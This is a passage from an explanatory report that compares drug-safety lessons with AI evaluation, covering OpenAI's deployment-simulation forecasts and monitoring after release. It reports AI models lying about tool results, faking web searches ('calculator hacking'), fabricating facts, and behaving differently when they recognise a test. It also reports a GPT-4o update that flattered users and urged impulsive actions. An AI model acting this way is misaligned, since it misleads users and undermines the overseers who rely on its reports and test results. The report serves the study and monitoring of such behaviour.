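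Serious hyperkalaemia was rare in RALES. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, a review of problems in treating heart failure, gives 14 cases with spironolactone and 10 with the placebo. By a rough calculation, with so few cases, the drug's true effect could be anywhere from cutting the risk by a third to tripling it. So even for closely monitored patients, the trial established the benefit much more firmly than the harm.

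### Ontario after the trial

Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues linked prescription and hospital records for more than 1.3 million people in Ontario aged 66 or over (*Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, 2004). The table covers those who took ACE inhibitors and had recently been hospitalized for heart failure.

| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 | Increase |
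|---|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 | 4.4 times |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 | 4.6 times |
| Deaths linked to hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 | 6.7 times |

The three rates had been stable until 1999 and rose within about three months of the trial's publication, according to *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, a commentary from CNGE, a French college of general practice teachers. A gradual change, such as an ageing population, would not easily explain such an abrupt rise. Juurlink and colleagues estimate that in 2001 there were 560 more admissions for hyperkalaemia than expected (285 to 754) and 73 more hospital deaths (27 to 120). If the extra prescribing caused the whole rise, there was one extra admission for roughly every 13 extra prescriptions.

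Deaths from all causes did not fall significantly in Ontario, but a study of this kind could easily miss a benefit from the drug. The prescription rate had risen by only 115 per 1,000 patients. If that meant an extra 11.5% of patients were taking the drug, and it cut their risk of death by the full 30%, deaths in the whole group would have fallen by only about 3%. The Ontario figures are good evidence of harm but can't settle whether the benefit held.

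### Why the harm rose

KevinMD's *Hyperkalemia from the RALES study* (2004), a doctor's blog post, attributed the hyperkalemia to combining spironolactone with ACE inhibitors. The combination is risky, but 97% of the patients in RALES also took an ACE inhibitor, so it can't explain why patients in Ontario did worse than those in the trial.

The Ontario patients differed from those in RALES. According to CNGE, they were 78 years old on average, 13 years older than the RALES patients, and 40% had diabetes. Most had a form of heart failure in which the heart fills poorly, whereas those in RALES had hearts that pump weakly. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites an American study in which prescribing rose sevenfold and 31% of patients were outside the RALES limits for creatinine or potassium.

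The mix of patients alone could account for a large increase in harm. Researchers writing on HCPLive (2006) found severe hyperkalaemia in 6% of their patients, compared with 2% in RALES. If 31% of patients were outside the limits, as in the other American study, and the rest had the trial's 2% rate, a rate of about 15% among those outside the limits would produce the overall 6%.

The trial's creatinine limit was also a poor guide to kidney function in older people, who tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine. Ko, Juurlink and colleagues studied 1,502 patients who left hospital with a prescription for spironolactone. Only 8% were above the limit, but nearly 17% had severe kidney disease, judged by an estimate of how well their kidneys filtered blood. A doctor who applied the limit exactly would have missed many of the patients with severe disease.

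Other drugs added to the danger. In Ko and colleagues' study, 23% of the patients left hospital with potassium supplements. CNGE reports that 15% of the Ontario patients took anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can also raise potassium. Antoniou, Hollands and colleagues report in *Trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole and risk of sudden death among patients taking spironolactone* that this common antibiotic raised the risk of hyperkalaemia more than twelvefold compared with amoxicillin. They add that doctors may wrongly attribute a sudden death in such a patient to heart disease, which would make the official count of hyperkalaemia deaths too low.

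Many patients also missed their blood tests. AAFP's *Inappropriate Use of Spironolactone in Heart Failure* summarises an American study in which fewer than 40% of patients had appropriate follow-up. Hyperkalaemia developed in 24% and was severe in 12%, and 3% needed a temporary pacemaker.

Higher doses are another common explanation, but the evidence for Ontario is weak. CNGE states, without giving a source, that Canadian doctors had only 75 mg tablets that patients couldn't split. Scotland has better data on dose.

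### Tayside: more prescriptions without more admissions

Wei, Struthers and colleagues suspected that doctors in Tayside, a Scottish region of about 400,000 patients, had managed spironolactone better. In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (2010), they linked prescriptions, laboratory results and hospital records.

| Tayside | Early 1999 | Late 2001 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients taking spironolactone | 1,018 | 2,067 | 2,564 |
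| Potassium tests on patients taking it | 5,246 | 10,534 | 17,649 |
| Spironolactone use per 100 heart failure patients on ACE inhibitors | 19.8 | 70.1 | 61.3 |
| Potassium above 6 mmol/l, per 100 of the same heart failure patients | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |

Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia stayed very low, with three in the first quarter of 1995 and two in the last quarter of 2001. Mild hyperkalaemia became more common, which would be expected if the drug was raising potassium and doctors were catching it early. Of the 578 patients whose potassium went above 6 mmol/l between 1995 and 2001, 78% stopped taking the drug and another 6% took a lower dose.

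Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring. Doctors tested each patient's potassium about five times in six months, on average, both before and after RALES, even though the number of patients had doubled by 2001. That was more often than the trial's own schedule of about four tests in the first six months and fewer later, although frequent tests on hospital inpatients may have raised the average.

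Stricter selection of patients is a less likely explanation. Among heart failure patients who developed hyperkalaemia, 76% had a previous creatinine level above 220 µmol/l, almost exactly the limit in RALES. Lower doses don't explain the result either, because about half of Tayside's heart failure patients took more than 25 mg a day.

The comparison with Ontario is still rough. Wei and colleagues included younger patients and did not adjust for other risk factors. Tayside's doctors may also have known the drug better, since they already prescribed it more in early 1999 (19.8 per 100 patients) than Ontario's doctors did in late 2001 (14.9). Admissions are also hard to compare. About 20 patients each quarter had potassium above 6 mmol/l, but only two or three people were admitted, so Scottish hospitals may have treated some people as outpatients whom Canadian hospitals would have admitted.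 The laboratory results don't depend on such decisions, and they also improved, although more testing would, if anything, have found more cases.

### Trial phases for AI

Some writers on medical AI have proposed stages of testing like those for drugs. *Artificial Intelligence in Glioma Imaging* (2019), a review of AI for brain tumour scans, describes four phases. The first tests a model on data without human users, and the last takes place after the model's launch. A hallucination benchmark belongs to the first phase, even if it measures a large gain.

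*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) proposes a period of routine use at a few sites before any wider release. Evaluators compare outcomes before and after the clinic starts using the system. They also check whether it fits the clinic's work, reflects current medical knowledge and changes clinicians' decisions, and whether the clinic can manage automation bias. This comparison has the same weakness as a therapy clinic's own records, because outcomes may change for other reasons. The Nairobi study avoided this problem by using a control group.

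A newer proposal, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), evaluates the underlying model separately from the product. Developers put the model through standard tests, then design further tests for each use. Close to release, they may run shadow trials, in which the system typically processes real cases without affecting care, followed by pilots or a gradual rollout. The proposal also allows time for users to learn the product. In Nairobi, for example, a pilot that ended after the first month would have found little change in diagnosis or treatment.

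### Where the comparison holds

RALES excluded patients with poor kidney function, who were the most likely to be harmed by spironolactone. Benchmarks also leave out some tasks, but designers of hallucination tests often seek out the hardest questions. The Ontario results are therefore a reason to expect that models will perform differently in real-world use than on benchmarks, but not that they will always perform worse.

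Conditions of use matter for models as they do for drugs. Taking an antibiotic with spironolactone can multiply the drug's danger, much as a change of workflow multiplied the hallucinations in GPT-4's medical notes. A good result can also change how a drug or model is used. Doctors prescribed spironolactone to patients who had been excluded from RALES, even though, according to CNGE, nobody ran a promotional campaign for it in Canada. People who hear that a chatbot makes far fewer errors may likewise start asking it about matters they used to take to a professional.

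Missed blood tests also closely resemble lawyers' failure to check the citations in AI-written briefs before filing them. In both cases, someone could have caught the problem with little effort before it did damage. But any doctor can interpret a potassium result, while checking a legal citation properly means reading the case.

### Where it breaks down

Therapy can lose some of its benefit outside trials because therapists differ, whereas every copy of an AI model is identical. But spironolactone tablets are identical too, and patients in Ontario were still harmed. Identical copies of a model also repeat the same mistake everywhere, although a developer can correct it everywhere at once.

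Drugs stay the same for much longer than AI models do. American regulators first approved spironolactone in 1960, according to the University of Dundee's account of the Scottish study. A finding from 2004 therefore still applied to the drug doctors prescribed in 2010. Juurlink and colleagues published their Ontario results almost five years after RALES. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in 13 months, with half a dozen versions in between. By the time a field study as slow as Ontario's was published, few people would still be using the model it tested.

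A developer can also train a model towards a test, adjusting it after each round of results. Drug companies can choose favourable patients, doses and comparisons, but they can't keep adjusting the molecule in this way. OpenAI did something close to training towards a test when it focused GPT-5's training on open-ended factual questions. A benchmark gain is therefore less trustworthy than a similar gain in a drug trial, at least until someone repeats the test with new questions.

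AI tests, however, are easy to repeat. RALES took nearly four and a half years from its first patient to publication, and no patient could take both the drug and the placebo over the same two years. A tester can ask an old and a new model the same questions in a day, and add the kinds of question the first test left out. If doctors had been able to test spironolactone this way, they would have learned how it affected patients with weak kidneys before prescribing it to them.

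The largest difference is that harm from a chatbot is harder to trace. In Tayside, a single patient number linked each prescription to later blood tests and hospital stays, whereas nothing links a chatbot's false answer to what the user did next. If someone takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice, the hospital may record the overdose but not the conversation. The problem is smaller for tools used inside clinics, and the trial of AI Consult followed patients for 14 days. But a clinic can study outcomes this way only if it records what the model told the clinician.

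### Should regulators treat AI like a medicine?

The best reason to copy drug regulation is that a staged release limits how many people are exposed while the harm is still unknown. This reason is even stronger for a chatbot, because an update can reach all its users on the day it is released. Drug trials also require researchers to compare the treatment with something else and to follow everyone they enrol. Few of the hallucination figures that developers publish come from studies that do both.

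The Ontario case is a weaker argument for approval before release than it may seem, because spironolactone was already on the market and prescriptions could surge after RALES was published without any further approval. In Tayside, repeated testing after patients started the drug seems to have protected them. Together, the two cases support monitoring AI in use, which the law already requires of some providers, more than they support making every model pass a trial first.

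The drug label is also worth copying. FDA's label for spironolactone now includes the trial's creatinine limit, instructions on when to stop the drug, and a recommendation to follow the trial's schedule of blood tests with an extra test after the first week. A developer could similarly publish the tasks it tested, the tools and reasoning settings it used, and how it counted abstentions. Publishing these details wouldn't delay anything, but it wouldn't be enough on its own, since many doctors ignored the schedule used in RALES. Still, a hospital could at least see when a figure applied only to a model with web search.

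The main drawback of requiring trials is delay. In the invented example from the start, the new model made 23,000 fewer errors a month in the field than the old one, so if a regulator held it back for six months, users would see 138,000 more errors. This assumes the gain is real, which the trial would be meant to test, but if it is, the delay would cause those errors whether or not anyone had doubted the gain. Requiring a new trial after each change would also discourage developers from fixing known faults, but without that requirement, the regulator's approval would be for a version that no longer existed.

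Chatbots also have no equivalent of a drug's list of approved uses. The same model drafts emails and answers questions about chemotherapy, and a trial of its emails would waste money. The approach used for drugs suits products with a defined medical purpose, such as AI Consult or a tool that summarises hospital records, because a regulator can specify the patients, the outcome and the comparison. Even for these products, it would make more sense to repeat the cheap tests after each update and save a full trial for a new use or a marked change in the results than to treat every version as a new drug.

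## Deployment simulation: forecasting field rates before release

Deployment simulation tries to estimate a new model's field rates before anyone uses it, which avoids the delay of a field study. The developer takes real conversations that people had with an earlier model and has the unreleased model write the next reply. OpenAI explained the method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The same team's research paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), compares the forecasts with what happened after release.

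### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
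4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, freeze it, and have a language model count the replies that match. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the frozen graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Random sampling accounts for the mix of tasks, so there is no need to estimate the weights w_k. OpenAI's factuality figures for GPT-5 on ChatGPT prompts had much the same advantage, but no published check compared them with live traffic. Deployment simulation includes that check as its fifth step.

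The simulation covers only one reply, so it can't show how the rest of a conversation would have changed with the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions, and nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, using data they already had.

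### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the harmful-content categories. Across the three releases after GPT-5, the real rate in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

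Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the prompts indicated no change, which counted as a wrong prediction. Without those cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. The three misses are still real failures, because the rate of extremist content in actual use rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4, and prompts that every model passes can't be used to predict such a rise.

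The 92% also covers only rates that changed by at least 1.5 times, which a developer can identify only after release. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with little change, the simulation predicted the right direction in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Before release, it would be more useful to know how often a forecast of a large change is right. Based on the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. Both misses were for GPT-5.2, where the simulation wrongly predicted that rates of graphic violence and help with violent crime would fall.

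### No better overall than assuming no change

The forecasts look accurate at first. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 times in 100,000. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

However, a high correlation is easy to achieve here because some categories are over a hundred times as common as others, and their order stays roughly the same from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

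The formal test gave the same answer. Williams and colleagues had registered its rules in advance, including the formula for scoring a forecast. If p is the forecast rate and θ the rate observed after release, the score is

−θ ln p − (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not better (p = 0.66, which means that a result at least this favourable would be quite likely even if the method had no advantage).

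This average depends on a few common behaviours. The simulation lost so much on "fabricated facts" that it would have come out ahead without that category. It gained almost as much on "lying about tools" and would have been far behind without it. A copying error in the registered forecast also gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The error favoured the simulation, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. Williams and colleagues disclose all this, which makes their other results easier to trust.

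The researchers point out that the simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. But these are by definition the categories on which the no-change forecast failed, so the comparison has the same weakness as a test built from one model's flagged conversations. In the other nine categories, the simulation had the smaller error in only three. A developer who mainly fears a sudden rise might still accept some false alarms in exchange for early warning.

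The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a drop of about 85%, but the rate roughly tripled.

Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the third step, the search for new misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search found it when Williams and colleagues later simulated that release. They know of no other significant new misbehaviour of this kind in ChatGPT over the period, so the evidence is a single success with a fairly common behaviour.

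### Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty

None of the 20 categories counts ordinary hallucinations. Three come close. The rates in the table are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | What the grader counts | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presenting something as true although the model's reasoning indicates that it is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
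| Concealed uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misreporting what a tool returned, or inventing a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The forecasts implied that the rate of fabricated facts would fall 52% from GPT-5.2's rate, but it rose 20%. They implied that the rate of concealed uncertainty would rise 39%, but it barely changed. Assuming no change would have been more accurate in both cases.

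The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation's forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. This category is relevant to hallucination because a model that invents a search result is making a claim its source does not support. The method can evidently predict a large change in this kind of behaviour, but it did not do so reliably.

The definition of fabricated facts also excludes most false statements, because it counts only those that the model's reasoning indicates are false. A date that the model confidently misremembers doesn't count. GPT-5.4's rate works out at about 0.3% of replies, whereas OpenAI earlier found major factual errors in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses to ChatGPT prompts. The two measures differ in many ways, but the gap suggests that the category covers only a small share of the false statements models make.

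According to OpenAI, the method could forecast any property of a model's behaviour in use. For ordinary hallucinations, it would need a grader that looks up facts instead of reading the model's reasoning. Checking each reply would take more work, but the sample could be much smaller. A sample of 10,000 replies would contain about 500 errors at an error rate of 5%, but probably none at 1.7 per 100,000.

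### Simulated tools and changing users

A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulated set-up differs from the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer the openings of its own real conversations, after its release. Call the resulting rate the replay rate. Then

forecast / actual = (forecast / replay) × (replay / actual)

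The ratio of forecast to replay reflects the change in conversations, because the model and the set-up are the same in both. The ratio of replay to actual reflects the set-up, because the model and the mix of conversations are the same. If the change in conversations halves the forecast and the set-up cuts it to a third, the forecast will be a sixth of the actual rate. If the set-up instead triples the forecast, the two errors partly cancel, and the forecast will be 1.5 times the actual rate.

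The simulation's set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict users. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the replies. It differed from the live product's software, and they have since changed it.

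Tools are harder to simulate. A web search may return different pages a month later, and a coding agent's commands depend on files that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues therefore had another model write the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge trying to tell a simulated run from the real one then chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

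The effect of changes in what people ask may not stay small. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, and a new tool or a much more capable model could change conversations far more. Rates also drift while a single model is in use. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain part of it. Williams and colleagues suggest taking conversations from the most recent weeks.

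### Evaluation awareness

Replayed conversations also give a model few signs that it is being tested. To measure this, Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2's runs from real use, the simulation and six groups of conventional tests, then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 which ones came from tests. They also had models check GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or overseen. The table includes four of the six groups.

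| Source of the runs | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
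| AIME (a mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Across all six groups, the detector identified between 98.9% and 100% of runs as tests. This shows only that the tests are easy to recognise, because the detector relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Many of its false alarms in real use came from people doing schoolwork or trying out the model. Recognising a mathematics problem as an exam question needn't change the answer, and GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about oversight while solving mathematics problems.

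Awareness of being tested is a greater concern in the scheming tests. A model read GPT-5.2's reasoning and rated how much this awareness had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rating was 1.14, compared with less than 0.001 in real use. These ratings are interpretations of the written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused a decision. A stronger test would present the same task with and without the cues that it is a test. OpenAI has written elsewhere that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

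None of the six groups is a standard hallucination benchmark, so the effect on hallucination rates is unknown. A model that detects a quiz might guess more, since most quizzes reward guessing, or it might check its facts more carefully than it would for an ordinary user.

Newer models may also recognise a simulation more often. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the several models that did the original work. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. On tasks where neither model showed awareness, it received 57% fewer, so awareness expressed in the models' reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

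### WildChat, a public substitute

Only OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's private conversations, but outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

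That is a good result for conversations up to three years old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Their companion study, which added two older models, o3 and GPT-5, found that 95% of the predictions were within about 11 times the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but not to tell a hospital what error rate to expect.

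WildChat did worst in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link most closely to agents, which include fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories, though this is a raw figure, and a behaviour that is rare in one of the samples can produce a very large ratio. The public data is therefore weakest for the behaviours closest to hallucination.

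Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonest and evasive conduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside auditor could avoid this problem by checking statements against the facts, which doesn't require access to the reasoning.

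Researchers can also use public conversations to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 reversed only 5 of the 105 pairwise rankings, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

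### Missing users and a shared grader

The 1.3 million conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, the coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files. A law firm that uploads contracts or a hospital with its own product built on GPT-5.4 therefore can't assume these rates apply to it. Leaving out attachments also removes many of the requests in which a model could misreport a supplied document.

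The study also covered only reasoning models. In August 2026, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of usage. According to OpenAI, the method cannot find failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

OpenAI also built the models, supplied the data, wrote the graders and judged the result. Registering the forecasts publicly limited its freedom to choose a flattering analysis, and the main comparison was unfavorable to the method. But the same GPT-5 graders marked both the simulated and the real conversations. If they missed half of all fabricated facts in each, the forecast could match the outcome perfectly while both were half the true rate. Because the test only measures how well the simulation predicts the graders' verdicts, it can't show whether those verdicts are right.

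### Use in later system cards

In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI still called the method experimental and warned of significant biases. By July it was more confident. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. It forecast 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work.

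Simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed by a factor of 1.5 in these categories, so a 10% change would be harder to believe without this comparison. But OpenAI accepted changes at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. With about eight categories, roughly one would pass by chance even if nothing had changed.

The same simulation showed an increase in fabricated facts. OpenAI did not consider the increase high-risk, because the overall rate was very low and the grader for this category was known to be less precise. Both reasons are fair, but a developer who discounts a forecast increase because the grader is imprecise should discount a forecast decrease just as much.

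OpenAI also could not check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much that the old forecasts and the new measurements were no longer comparable. It says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future. A developer could do this by keeping a copy of the old simulation and its graders, and running those graders on the new model's real conversations before switching to the improved simulation.

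## Monitoring after release: what can be measured, by whom, and under what rules

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o. The update had done well in offline tests and a small live trial, but it made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

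### Why the checks before release missed the problem

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and launched the update.

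None of the offline tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The A/B test failed to catch it because OpenAI relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measured whether users liked the answers. OpenAI had also just added thumbs ratings to the rewards used in training. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a more sycophantic model could earn higher rewards in training and then look better in the trial. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI was counting sycophantic responses directly in its live tests.

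Monitoring after release worked much faster. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But many users can recognise flattery, and a similar rise in wrong dates or misreported court rulings could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

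Until then, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some volunteers try certain models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The post doesn't specify how much hallucination would block a launch, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has kept that promise.

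### How many answers someone has to check

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an update has cut the share of answers containing a hallucination from 2% to 1%. It grades one random sample of answers from before the update and another from after it. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, each sample needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers. The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (called 80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. In this case n is about 2,300, so the hospital must grade about 4,600 answers in total. A fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 answers per sample, while a fall from 20% to 10% would take only about 200. Further improvements therefore become harder to confirm as a product gets better.

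The formula also assumes the answers are independent. Ten answers from one long conversation are less informative than ten from different users, because a model that makes a mistake early often repeats it.

Small audits that find no errors are easy to overrate. If a reviewer finds no errors in n answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, since at that rate an audit of n answers would find no errors about 5% of the time. Penda's audit of 100 cases found none, which on its own could rule out only error rates above about 3%. A law firm that tries 30 questions before buying a research tool and finds no errors can rule out only rates above about 10%.

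### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Most monitoring relies on an automated grader, which makes mistakes of its own. Let sensitivity be the share of hallucinated answers that the grader flags, and specificity the share of sound answers that it passes. Then

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the formula given earlier for OpenAI's grader, solved for the true rate. If a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 97% flags 6% of answers, the true rate is about 3.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, it would correctly flag 31 of the 39 that contain a hallucination and wrongly flag 29 of the 961 that don't, so nearly half of its flags would be false alarms.

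When hallucinations are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. With a specificity of 95%, the same 6% would mean a true rate of 1.3%, and with 98% it would mean 5.1%. If the grader had wrongly flagged six of 200 sound answers in testing, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 94% to 99%, and the true hallucination rate anywhere from zero to about 6%. Testing the grader on more answers that people have already checked would narrow that range, whereas running it on another 10,000 unchecked answers would barely change it.

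A change in percentage points is easier to estimate. If the observed rate falls from 6% to 5% with the same grader, the true rate has fallen by about 1.3 points, whether the specificity is 94% or 99%. The proportional cut, which developers usually advertise, is much less certain. It would be a third if the specificity were 97%, but 100% if it were 95%. These estimates assume that the grader is equally accurate on both models' answers.

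### What complaints miss

User reports cost little and cover every kind of request, but people can report only the errors they notice. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article, describes a Toronto data analyst who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The answer in Google's AI Overview, the summary that often appears above the search results, was that there were no credible reports of his death. The analyst could spot the mistake because a Daily Mail headline about Hogan's death appeared directly below. Another AI Overview in the article gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in 1986, but few readers would have had reason to question the date.

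Complaints can exaggerate an improvement when the remaining errors are harder to notice. Suppose that in every 1,000 answers an old model makes 60 obvious errors and 20 convincing ones, while a new model makes 20 obvious errors and 40 convincing ones. If users notice half of the obvious errors and one in 20 of the convincing ones, they will notice 31 errors from the old model and 12 from the new one, a fall of 61%. But the total number of errors has fallen by only 25%, from 80 to 60, and the number of convincing errors has doubled.

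Complaints are still useful for spotting a sudden change or a new kind of failure, as the GPT-4o episode shows. Public records of AI incidents have a similar bias. A workshop participant quoted in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) said that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers. The report, for the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

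### Who can see what

Grading a random sample of real conversations would avoid the bias in complaints, but it requires examining people's private messages. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of what someone did can still identify them. Rao and colleagues also say that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing.

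Privacy therefore limits both which conversations a developer can sample and how many, as it did for OpenAI's forecasts of field rates. Suppose a developer cannot sample 40% of a model's use, and the hallucination rate is 2% in the part it can sample and 6% in the rest. The overall rate is 3.6%, but the developer will measure 2% however many conversations it grades.

Business customers can fill some of this gap. A hospital, for example, can check a summary against the patient's record, which the developer often can't. But a hospital that checks 100 summaries a week would need 23 weeks to collect a sample of 2,300, and the developer might have changed the model by then. Several hospitals could pool their results if they used the same product and grading rules. Even an employer may not know how much its staff use AI, since some ask work questions through personal accounts.

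Outside auditors usually can't see users' conversations, so they put their own questions to the live product. This tests the search tool, the system prompt and whatever version is running that day, but the questions won't reflect the mix that users really ask unless the auditors have a good source for them.

### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

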